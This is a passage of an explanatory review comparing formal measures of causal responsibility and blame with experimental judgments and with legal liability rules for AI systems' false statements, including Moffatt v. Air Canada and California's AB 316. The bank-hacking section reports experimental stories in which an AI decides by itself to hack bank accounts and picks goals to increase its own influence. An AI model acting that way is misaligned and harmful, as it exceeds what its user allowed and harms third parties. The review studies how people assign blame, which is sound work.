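Psychologists have tested whether the formal measures describe how people assign blame, first with teams playing simple games and later with stories about AI systems. A measure that doesn't match people's judgments is a poor description of them, but it could still be right about who deserves blame, since those judgments can be inconsistent or unfair.

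### Team games

*Spreading the blame* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2010) was the first paper to test Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility on people. Sixty-nine participants each played ten rounds of a game in a team with three computer players. Everyone had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram, and the participant then rated each player's responsibility for the team's win or loss from 0 to 10. Each participant played under one of three rules: the team lost if its members' errors added up to more than 6, if anyone was off by more than 2, or if nobody got the exact number.

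Suppose a team loses the round if any player is off by more than 2. John is off by 4, Toby by 3, Mark by 2 and Kathy by 1. Either John's or Toby's error alone is enough to lose the round, like the training and the instruction in the either-enough case. The but-for test gives all four players 0. A model that sets responsibility equal to the size of the error gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, multiplied by 10 to fit the scale, gives John and Toby 5 each and the other two 0.

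Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility fitted best, with a median correlation of 0.61 with participants' ratings, compared with 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for matching. It was the best model for 52 participants, and matching was best for the other 17. However, ratings also rose with the size of the error, even when a larger error didn't change the result. Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggest that a weighted version of the measure might fit better.

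A simpler explanation is that people divide responsibility among everyone who failed. *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) tested this with a team that wins only if C, D and at least one of A and B succeed. In one experiment, 61 students rated each player's blame for a loss from 0 to 10. The table compares A's average rating with A's degree of responsibility under the original and modified definitions, in cases where A failed.

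| Who succeeded | Original degree | Modified degree | Average blame for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5.75 |
| B only | 1/4 | 0 | 3.69 |
| C only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 6.00 |
| C and D | 1 | 1 | 6.95 |

Participants blamed A much less when B, who could have replaced A, succeeded than when C did. Equal division predicts the same blame for A in both situations, because three players failed in each. The original degree puts all four situations in the right order, although the difference between 5.75 and 6.00 was not statistically significant. The modified degree, which works better for the refund example, does worse here. Under it, A's failure is not part of any cause of the loss if B succeeded, but participants still gave A more than a third of the maximum blame. Perhaps they blamed A for failing at its own task, whether or not that affected the team.

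When all four players failed, participants blamed C and D more than A and B, although every player's degree of responsibility is 1/3. Halpern's suggestion to count the different changes that would make an event critical could explain this. C's failure becomes critical in two ways (if D and A succeed, or if D and B do), but A's becomes critical in only one.

A more serious mismatch concerns how important each player looked before the game, which Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) call criticality in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*. A player is fully critical if the team can't win without them, and less critical if others could take their place. When every player failed, the 40 participants held a player more responsible if the team had needed all of them to succeed than if it had needed only one. Chockler and Halpern's degree predicts the reverse. With two players, it is 1/2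 if both had to succeed and 1 if either player's success was enough.

In the either-enough case, the customer gets the right answer only if both companies act well, while in the both-needed case it is enough for one of them to act well. If people judged the companies as they judged these players, they would hold each company more responsible in the either-enough case, where its degree is lower.

When Lagnado and colleagues kept criticality constant, responsibility ratings still rose as fewer changes were needed to make a player decisive. The degree of responsibility alone had a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings, and combining it with criticality raised this to 0.90. Criticality could also explain why people feel less responsible for not helping a victim when other bystanders are present. The degree doesn't explain this, because it is 1 for each bystander however many there are, as it is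 for each of the hundred doctors who all left a patient untreated.

People also care about what a player tried to do. In *The dice are cast* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Kareev, 2010), players chose between dice with different prices and odds, and their team won if the total was high enough. Both the choice and the roll affected ratings, but more participants based their ratings on the choice. Degree of blame and blameworthiness fit those participants' ratings better than degree of responsibility, which depends on the roll.

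### The bank-hacking experiments

Carro and Lagnado used several versions of their story about the AI that hacked bank accounts across five studies. Nobody in the story is misled, so it is only analogous to the refund example. The user, Henry Brown, is more like the operator than the customer, because he instructs the AI. Participants rated each party on separate 0-to-100 scales for causality, blame and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party's contribution.

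In Study 1, 50 participants judged a scenario in which a user, Brown, asked an AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decided by itself to hack the accounts. Participants rated the AI at 80.4 for causality and 78.4 for blame, and the user at 42.2 and 45. If the request and the hack were both necessary for the losses, each has a degree of responsibility of 1, so that measure does not predict a difference between the user and the AI. However, participants thought the losses were more likely to happen without the user (38.3) than without the AI (16.1), which could explain part of the gap.

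That explanation fails for one version in Study 2, in which Brown explicitly ordered the AI to hack the bank. Participants thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without the user as without the AI, but they now rated the user higher for causality (82) than the AI (62.2). The degree of responsibility is again 1 for both. A rule that assigns more responsibility to whoever acted last would also fail, because the AI acted last.

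In a third version, the AI also chose the goal. Brown only mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign, and the AI decided that money would increase its own influence. The ratings were almost the same as when Brown had asked the AI for money, so they depended on who chose the harmful means but hardly on who chose the goal.

Study 3 swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The table combines its results with those of Study 2.

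| Part played | Human's foresight | Human's blame | AI's foresight | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the hack | 81.0 | 86.8 | 64.8 | 57.3 |
| Carries out an ordered hack | 75.6 | 87.1 | 52.0 | 47.5 |
| Asks only for money | 42.4 | 49.7 | 32.4 | 25.9 |
| Decides to hack | 80.7 | 93.9 | 68.9 | 73.8 |

Degree of blame fits these ratings fairly well. If an act was necessary for the losses, its degree of blame is the probability the agent assigned to the losses following from it. The foresight ratings are a rough substitute for that probability, and they rise and fall with the blame ratings. For example, participants rated the human who asked only for money about half as high on foresight, and a little over half as high on blame, as the human who ordered the hack. Blameworthiness without costs makes the same prediction. This evidence is not conclusive, because participants may have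 rated an agent's foresight higher after deciding to blame that agent.

Foresight also doesn't fully explain why participants blamed the human more than the AI. For the same act, they rated the human 20 to 40 points higher on blame, but only 10 to 24 points higher on foresight. Every formal measure gives a human and an AI the same score if their equations, beliefs and costs are the same. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to depart from its instructions. A modeller could represent this by assigning the AI a higher cost for refusing, but would have to make up the value.

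Norms and intentions explain some of the other differences. A user who asks for money breaks no rule, while an AI that hacks a bank does, so a graded normality ranking makes the hack the better cause. If the user orders the hack, both acts break a rule, and the ranking does not explain why he gets the higher rating. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test of intention distinguishes the two users, because Brown intends the illegal transfers if he orders them, but not if the possibility never occurred to him. However, the test only determines whether he intended them, so it can't predict how far apart the ratings should be.

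Other experiments suggest that people judge those who carry out a decision differently from those who make it. In *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020), participants blamed deciders for bad outcomes without praising them for good ones, but did not show this asymmetry when judging implementers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule that unintended good outcomes earn no praise fits the judgments about deciders, but does not explain why participants judged implementers differently.

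### Adding the developer and splitting the AI

Study 4 added the developer, which had either ignored worrying test results or never run the tests.

| | Causality, user orders the hack | Blame, user orders the hack | Causality, AI decides to hack | Blame, AI decides to hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 85.7 | 87.5 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| AI | 54.3 | 49.2 | 73.3 | 68.5 |
| Developer | 77.9 | 77.8 | 81.8 | 82.2 |

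When the AI decided to hack, adding a developer to the story lowered the user's causality rating from 50.9 to 38.1 and his blame rating from 49.7 to 36.4, even though the new story also said that the user had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised. The AI's ratings did not change significantly. When the user had ordered the hack, neither his ratings nor the AI's changed significantly.

This pattern doesn't fit a model that scores each party separately or one that divides a fixed total among them. Adding another necessary contribution leaves everyone else's degree of responsibility at 1. This is right for the AI and for the user who ordered the hack, but wrong for the user who asked only for money. If any one party could have prevented the harm without sacrificing anything, a Shapley division gives two parties 1/2 each and three parties 1/3 each, so it wrongly predicts that the AI's share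 falls as much as the user's. It also keeps total blame constant, but when the AI decided to hack, the blame ratings add up to 187 with the developer and 123 without it.

The blame given to the user who ordered the hack is another problem for blameworthiness, which is based on how much harm he could have prevented. With the developer in the story, participants rated the likelihood of the losses without the user's order at 58.8, compared with 24.0 without the developer, perhaps because they thought someone else would have given such a dangerous AI the same order. Blameworthiness would therefore assign the user much less blame when the developer is included, unless he had no idea that his order was replaceable. But participants rated his blame at 87.5 with the developer and 86.8 without. Beckers's account fits better because it does not excuse people for contributions that turn out to be redundant.

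Participants rated a developer that never ran the tests as having less foresight than one that ignored the results (61.7 versus 80.8), but blamed it slightly more (82.2 versus 77.8). Judging each developer by its actual beliefs would put less blame on the one that never ran the tests, so degree of blame can match these ratings only if it uses the beliefs that the developer should have had.

Study 5 divided the AI into a language model, which planned the hack, and an agentic tool, which carried it out. When the user had ordered the hack, the split made little difference. When the AI had chosen the means, the split lowered the user's causality rating from 50.9 to 25.0 and his blame rating from 49.7 to 28.2. Participants rated the language model 68.7 for causality and the tool 78.4. Carro and Lagnado report that the AI's causality rating fell from 79.5 to 68.7, but 68.7 is the language model's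 rating alone. The average of the two components, which they say they used, is 73.5.

Splitting the AI leaves the user's degree of responsibility at 1 whether or not he chose the harmful means, because the plan and its execution were both necessary. Under a Shapley division, his share falls in both cases. People lowered his ratings only when he had not chosen the harmful means. An operator that had only told its chatbot to reassure customers might therefore be blamed less if it described the chatbot as several components, even though the instruction and the chatbot were unchanged.

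### Chatbots and autonomous machines

*Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents* (Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, 2025) used a story closer to the refund example, because the harm follows a conversation. A clinician recommends a mental-health chatbot to a patient, who harms herself a few hours after using it. In other versions, she talks to a human helpline worker instead. The chatbot or worker was caring, followed a script, or was uncaring. The 298 participants rated everyone involved.

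Participants' ratings of causality and blame did not differ significantly between the chatbot and its developer, however caring the chatbot was. But they blamed an uncaring human worker much more than the person who had trained him. Chockler and Halpern's equal scores along a chain therefore fit the chatbot results better than the human ones. Degree of blame fits the chatbot results less well than it fits the hacking story, because participants thought the developer could foresee the harm better than a scripted or uncaring chatbot could, but did not blame the developer significantly more.

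The chatbot and the human worker also got similar ratings for causality and blame, unlike the AI and the human in the hacking story. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) likewise found no special leniency towards machines in three studies with 628 participants. The studies used stories about driving, medicine and war in which a person and a machine acted independently. Participants blamed whichever of them broke a norm, and breaking a norm had the same effect on blame for both.

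Their stories involved no instructions, so nobody could excuse the machine for obeying. This can only be part of the explanation, because an AI that decided on its own to hack a bank still got less blame than a human who did the same. In *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, almost 5,000 respondents also blamed human drivers more than intelligent cars when both had made mistakes. It remains unclear when people treat machines more leniently than humans.

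Meier and colleagues also found that blaming one agent more reduced blame for the other. This fits better with people dividing a limited amount of blame than with people judging each agent separately. In the hacking story, however, people blamed the developer a lot without significantly reducing their blame for the AI.

There is some evidence about which parties people distinguish when a chatbot makes a false statement, but less about how much they blame each one. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) studied apologies for chatbot errors, including factual errors and fabricated content, and found that participants distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), some participants blamed the programmer or developer for what an AI did, while others criticised the user for not understanding its limits or not walking away. People might similarly criticise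 a customer who trusted what a chatbot said about refunds.

### When the shares must add up

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. Each participant judged two of four stories. In one, a cloned voice convinced a man that a kidnapping was real, so the harm came through a false belief, as in the refund example.

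About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told everyone that an AI cannot legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the company, the user and the victim. Participants often moved at least some of the AI's share to the user or the victim instead of giving it all to the company. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases in which a participant had blamed the AI, depending on how one measures the shift.

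Removing the AI from a Shapley division can also shift most of its share to the misled customer. Suppose the AI and the customer both join the earlier either-enough calculation, and each can prevent the false belief at a cost of 5. They then get 0.408 each, and each company gets 0.067. Without the AI, the customer's share rises to 0.683 and each company's to 0.133.

The mock jurors' percentages had to add up to 100, so any fault they took from the AI had to go to someone else. The participants who judged the bank hack rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame one party less without blaming another more. The question format may therefore explain some of the shift in blame towards victims, and a test of the refund example would need to try both formats.

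## How the law divides liability for an AI system's false statement

The mock jurors' percentages had to add up to 100, but in a real case a wrongdoer may have to pay more than its percentage of the damages.

In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) distinguish three types of liability. Under joint liability, each wrongdoer owes the full amount and has no claim against the others. Under several liability, each owes only a set share. Under joint and several liability, each owes the full amount but can recover the others' shares from them.

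Several liability and joint and several liability both need a rule for setting shares. Under comparative fault, a judge or jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and any percentage assigned to the injured person reduces what she receives. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), describes the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured person brought the injury on themselves.

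### The whole sum or a share

In the both-needed case, degrees of responsibility resemble joint and several liability. The training and the instruction each score 1, just as each company would owe the customer her whole loss. Although the scores add up to more than 1, she can collect her loss only once. A Shapley division is more like comparative fault, because its shares add up to a fixed total.

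When either company's conduct alone would have been enough to cause the harm, each company's degree of responsibility falls to 1/2, but its liability to the customer stays the same. Chockler and Halpern give the example of Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at Ned's $100 bottle. If both rocks hit at once and either would have broken the bottle, Suzy and Billy each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but if Billy has no money, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy. Chockler and Halpern then ask whether anything should change if it takes both rocks to break the bottle, in which case each degree is 1. Under joint and several liability, Ned can recover $100 from either of them in both versions.

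Whether a wrongdoer counts as a cause predicts what they owe better than their degree of responsibility does. Under the 2001 form of the Halpern–Pearl definition, the training and the instruction are each a cause in both cases. The modified form would need an extra rule that being part of a cause is enough for liability.

Chockler and Halpern also think courts would probably hold Billy partly responsible if Suzy's rock hit first. They cite no case, and it is hard to see why Billy should pay for a bottle his rock never touched. If they are right, the developer could be liable even in the override case, where its training did not cause the false belief.

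Friedenberg and Halpern think that courts consider more than blameworthiness when they make one defendant pay everything, but expect blameworthiness to matter when that defendant later tries to recover money from the others. This removes most of the conflict, because courts can use causation and fault to decide whom the customer may sue for the full amount, and a division of the group's blame to decide how the companies share it.

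Liability has to cover the whole loss, even when the shares of blame add up to less than 1. In the both-needed case, the earlier calculation gave the developer 0.3 and the operator 0.6, leaving 0.1 unassigned because prevention would have cost something. If the customer lost $600, the same 1:2 ratio would have the developer pay $200 and the operator $400.

### Losses that grow in stages

Ferey and Dehez apply the Shapley value to cases in which one wrongdoer causes an injury and others make it worse. They start from the damage each group would have caused without the others, whereas Friedenberg and Halpern start from what each group could have prevented. Ferey and Dehez also require that no group pay less than the damage it would have caused alone, or more than the damage it added to the total.

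Suppose the first wrongdoer causes damage d₁ and the second adds d₂, which could not have happened without the first. The first must pay all of d₁, and the limits allow any split of d₂. The Shapley value divides d₂ equally, so the first pays d₁ + d₂/2 and the second pays d₂/2. If a third wrongdoer adds d₃, all three split that part equally. No wrongdoer pays for damage that others did before them.

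The main example is an English case, *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001). Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak after childhood polio, worked for the bank and fell on its badly maintained forecourt. A hospital trust then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank settled with her for the entire loss of £165,953 and claimed a contribution from the trust. The Court of Appeal attributed £53,945 of the damage to the fall and £112,008 to the amputation. It held the bank 25% responsible for the amputation and the trust 75%, so the bank bore about £81,947 and the trust £84,006. An equal split of the amputation damages would have left the bank with £109,949.

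Ferey and Dehez describe the court's logic as exactly that of a weighted Shapley value, in which the judge gives the parties unequal weights. This is weak evidence that courts follow the formula, because any split of the £112,008 fits some pair of weights. The court could have contradicted the formula only by making the trust pay towards the fall. The formula also doesn't supply the 25% and 75%. The bank's negligence and the trust's were both necessary for the amputation, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1 for it, but the court judged that the doctors' negligence was much more responsible.

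The American Law Institute recommends a similar method in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, dividing the damage first by cause and then dividing each part by responsibility. In its example, A parks dangerously and B carelessly crashes into A's car. While B stands in the road inspecting the damage, C hits him. C does not contribute to the damage to B's car, but all three contribute to B's injuries.

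The refund customer suffers only one loss, so there are no stages to separate. In the case where both companies were needed to cause the loss, each alone would have caused nothing, and each added the whole $600 once the other was involved, so any split is within the limits. The Shapley value gives $300 each because it ignores what prevention would have cost.

In the either-enough case, the limits contradict each other. Each company should pay at least $600, because it would have caused the whole loss alone, but it should also pay nothing, because it added nothing to the loss the other would have caused. Ferey and Dehez treat such cases in a separate paper, *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (2016). They again use the Shapley value, which would split the loss equally here. Joint and several liability avoids the contradiction by creating two kinds of debt.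 Each company owes the customer the $600 it would have caused alone, but the two companies together bear only $600.

Making the payments add up to the loss can weaken deterrence. Ferey and Dehez note that minimising the total social cost of accidents may require the first wrongdoer to pay d₁ + d₂ and the second to pay d₂. In Mrs Webb's case, that would have come to £277,961. They acknowledge the trade-off, but think it could be unfair to charge wrongdoers for more than they caused.

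### Air Canada's chatbot

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's findings in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* fit the variables of the refund example, with a bereavement fare in place of a refundable ticket.

| Variable | In this case | What the tribunal had |
|---|---|---|
| T | how training had shaped the chatbot, if it had any | no evidence |
| I | what Air Canada had told the chatbot to do | no evidence |
| O = 1 | it said customers could claim the reduced fare after travelling | Moffatt's screenshot |
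| F = 1 | Air Canada did not accept claims after travel | the airline's webpage |
| B = 1 | Moffatt believed the chatbot | Moffatt's account, which the tribunal accepted |

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that its statement was inaccurate or misleading and was made negligently, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Proving these elements doesn't require an equation for O. The tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page.

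The airline's negligence was an omission, a failure to take reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. If the travel company in the refund example made the same omission, and proper checks would have blocked the false sentence whatever produced it, the omission would have a degree of responsibility of 1 in all three cases. A court could therefore make the operator pay without knowing how the training and the instruction interacted. Their interaction would matter only if the operator then claimed a contribution from the developer.

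The chatbot's reply also contained a link to the page with the correct policy. If reading that page would have corrected Moffatt's belief, the failure to read it has a degree of responsibility of 1. In the earlier either-enough calculation, a customer who could have checked with little effort got 0.683 of the blame. The tribunal assigned Moffatt no blame because it saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Halpern's normality ranking leaves this judgment about what customers ought to do to the modeller.

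The award also depends on a counterfactual. The tribunal aimed to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the misrepresentation, which amounts to setting O to 0. Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 for two flights that would have cost $979.48 at the bereavement rate. The tribunal awarded the difference, $650.88, plus interest and fees.

### Keeping the AI out of the division

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The California Senate Judiciary Committee later cited the case as an attempt to blame an AI, relying on a news report that attributed the member's wording to the airline. In June 2025, the committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded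 with such a defence. The bill before it, AB 316, would rule the defence out.

The bill became law in October 2025 and, according to the law firm Baker Botts, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it covers both companies in the refund example. They may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Business groups had worried that this rule would also exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 in response, a change that the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) describes as a clarification, and the final text expressly allows all three kinds of evidence.

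In the group calculation for the either-enough case, counting the AI as a member reduced each company's share from 0.4 to 0.133. AB 316 stops a company from seeking that reduction by arguing that the model acted on its own, but it does not determine who takes over the AI's share. Each company can still present evidence of the fault of "any other person or entity", which includes the other company and the customer. A jury could therefore shift some of the AI's share to the customer, much as some of the mock jurors shifted it to the victim.

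When either company's conduct alone would have been enough to cause the false statement, each can still excuse itself by pointing to the other, because that argument is about causation. Randomness in the chatbot's answers makes the rule against blaming the chatbot harder to apply. An operator is allowed to show that its instruction raised the rate of false answers only from 40% to 60%, but not to argue that the chatbot produced this one by itself. A jury could find it hard to tell these two arguments apart.

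Burgess suggests eventually extending responsibility to AI agents, once tracing it to particular people becomes impractical. He imagines the law treating an agent first as an artefact, then as a minor and later as a responsible individual. If total liability is fixed, giving the agent a share would again reduce the companies' shares, and the customer could collect the agent's share only if the agent had money or somebody else had to pay on its behalf.

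Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, the AI itself can't be liable either, because a manufacturer must be a natural or legal person. DataGuidance (2024) reported that the directive treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is also liable, even without fault. A company can therefore owe compensation even if its degree of blame is 0, so liability under the directive is closer to the degree of responsibility than to the degree of blame. Several companies can be jointly and severally liable for the same damage, and the one that pays may have a claim against the others.

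The refund customer could not use the directive, however, because she lost only money. According to EUbusiness, it covers personal injury, damage to property and damage to data. A customer who took a dangerous medicine because a chatbot had called it safe might be able to use it, if a court regarded the chatbot as a defective product.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the directive into national law. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) applies the directive to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, one day earlier than the original text provided. The EU also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies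 that build and deploy a system. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers disagree about whether to bring such rules back.

### Duties, proof and ability to pay

Contributing to a loss does not by itself make a company liable for it. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their relationship as service provider and consumer. The developer in the refund example has no such relationship with the customer. Unless a court found another basis for a duty, the developer could owe her nothing even with a degree of responsibility of 1. Requiring a duty also limits which omissions create liability. A friend who could have warned the customer about the chatbot but didn't would not normally have to compensate her.

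Courts can also decide a case when the causal facts remain uncertain, because one side bears the burden of proof. Moffatt had to prove the claim on a balance of probabilities, meaning that it was more likely than not to be true. In the two-by-two experiment, the probability that the instruction was necessary for the false statement was between 1/3 and 1, and the probability for the training was between 0.25 and 0.92. Both ranges include values above and below 0.5, so a customer who had to prove that a particular company's contribution was probably necessary would fail against both companies, even though removing both contributions would have prevented the statement with a probability of at least 0.83. If each company instead had to prove that its own contribution was probably unnecessary, both would fail. AB 316 leaves the burden of proof with the customer.

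A court may hold missing evidence against the party that should have supplied it. Air Canada gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal inferred that the evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 per flight. It also rejected Air Canada's defence based on its contract terms because the airline had not provided them. If courts treated missing training records and system prompts the same way, developers and operators would have a reason to keep them.

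The formal measures also don't account for whether a party can pay. Suppose the two companies should each bear half of the customer's $600 loss, but the travel company goes bankrupt. Under several liability, the developer pays $300 and the customer never recovers the rest. Under joint and several liability, the developer pays $600 and has a worthless claim for $300 against the travel company. The companies' shares of the blame are the same under both rules, but joint and several liability places the cost of the bankruptcy on a company that helped to mislead the customer instead of on the customer.
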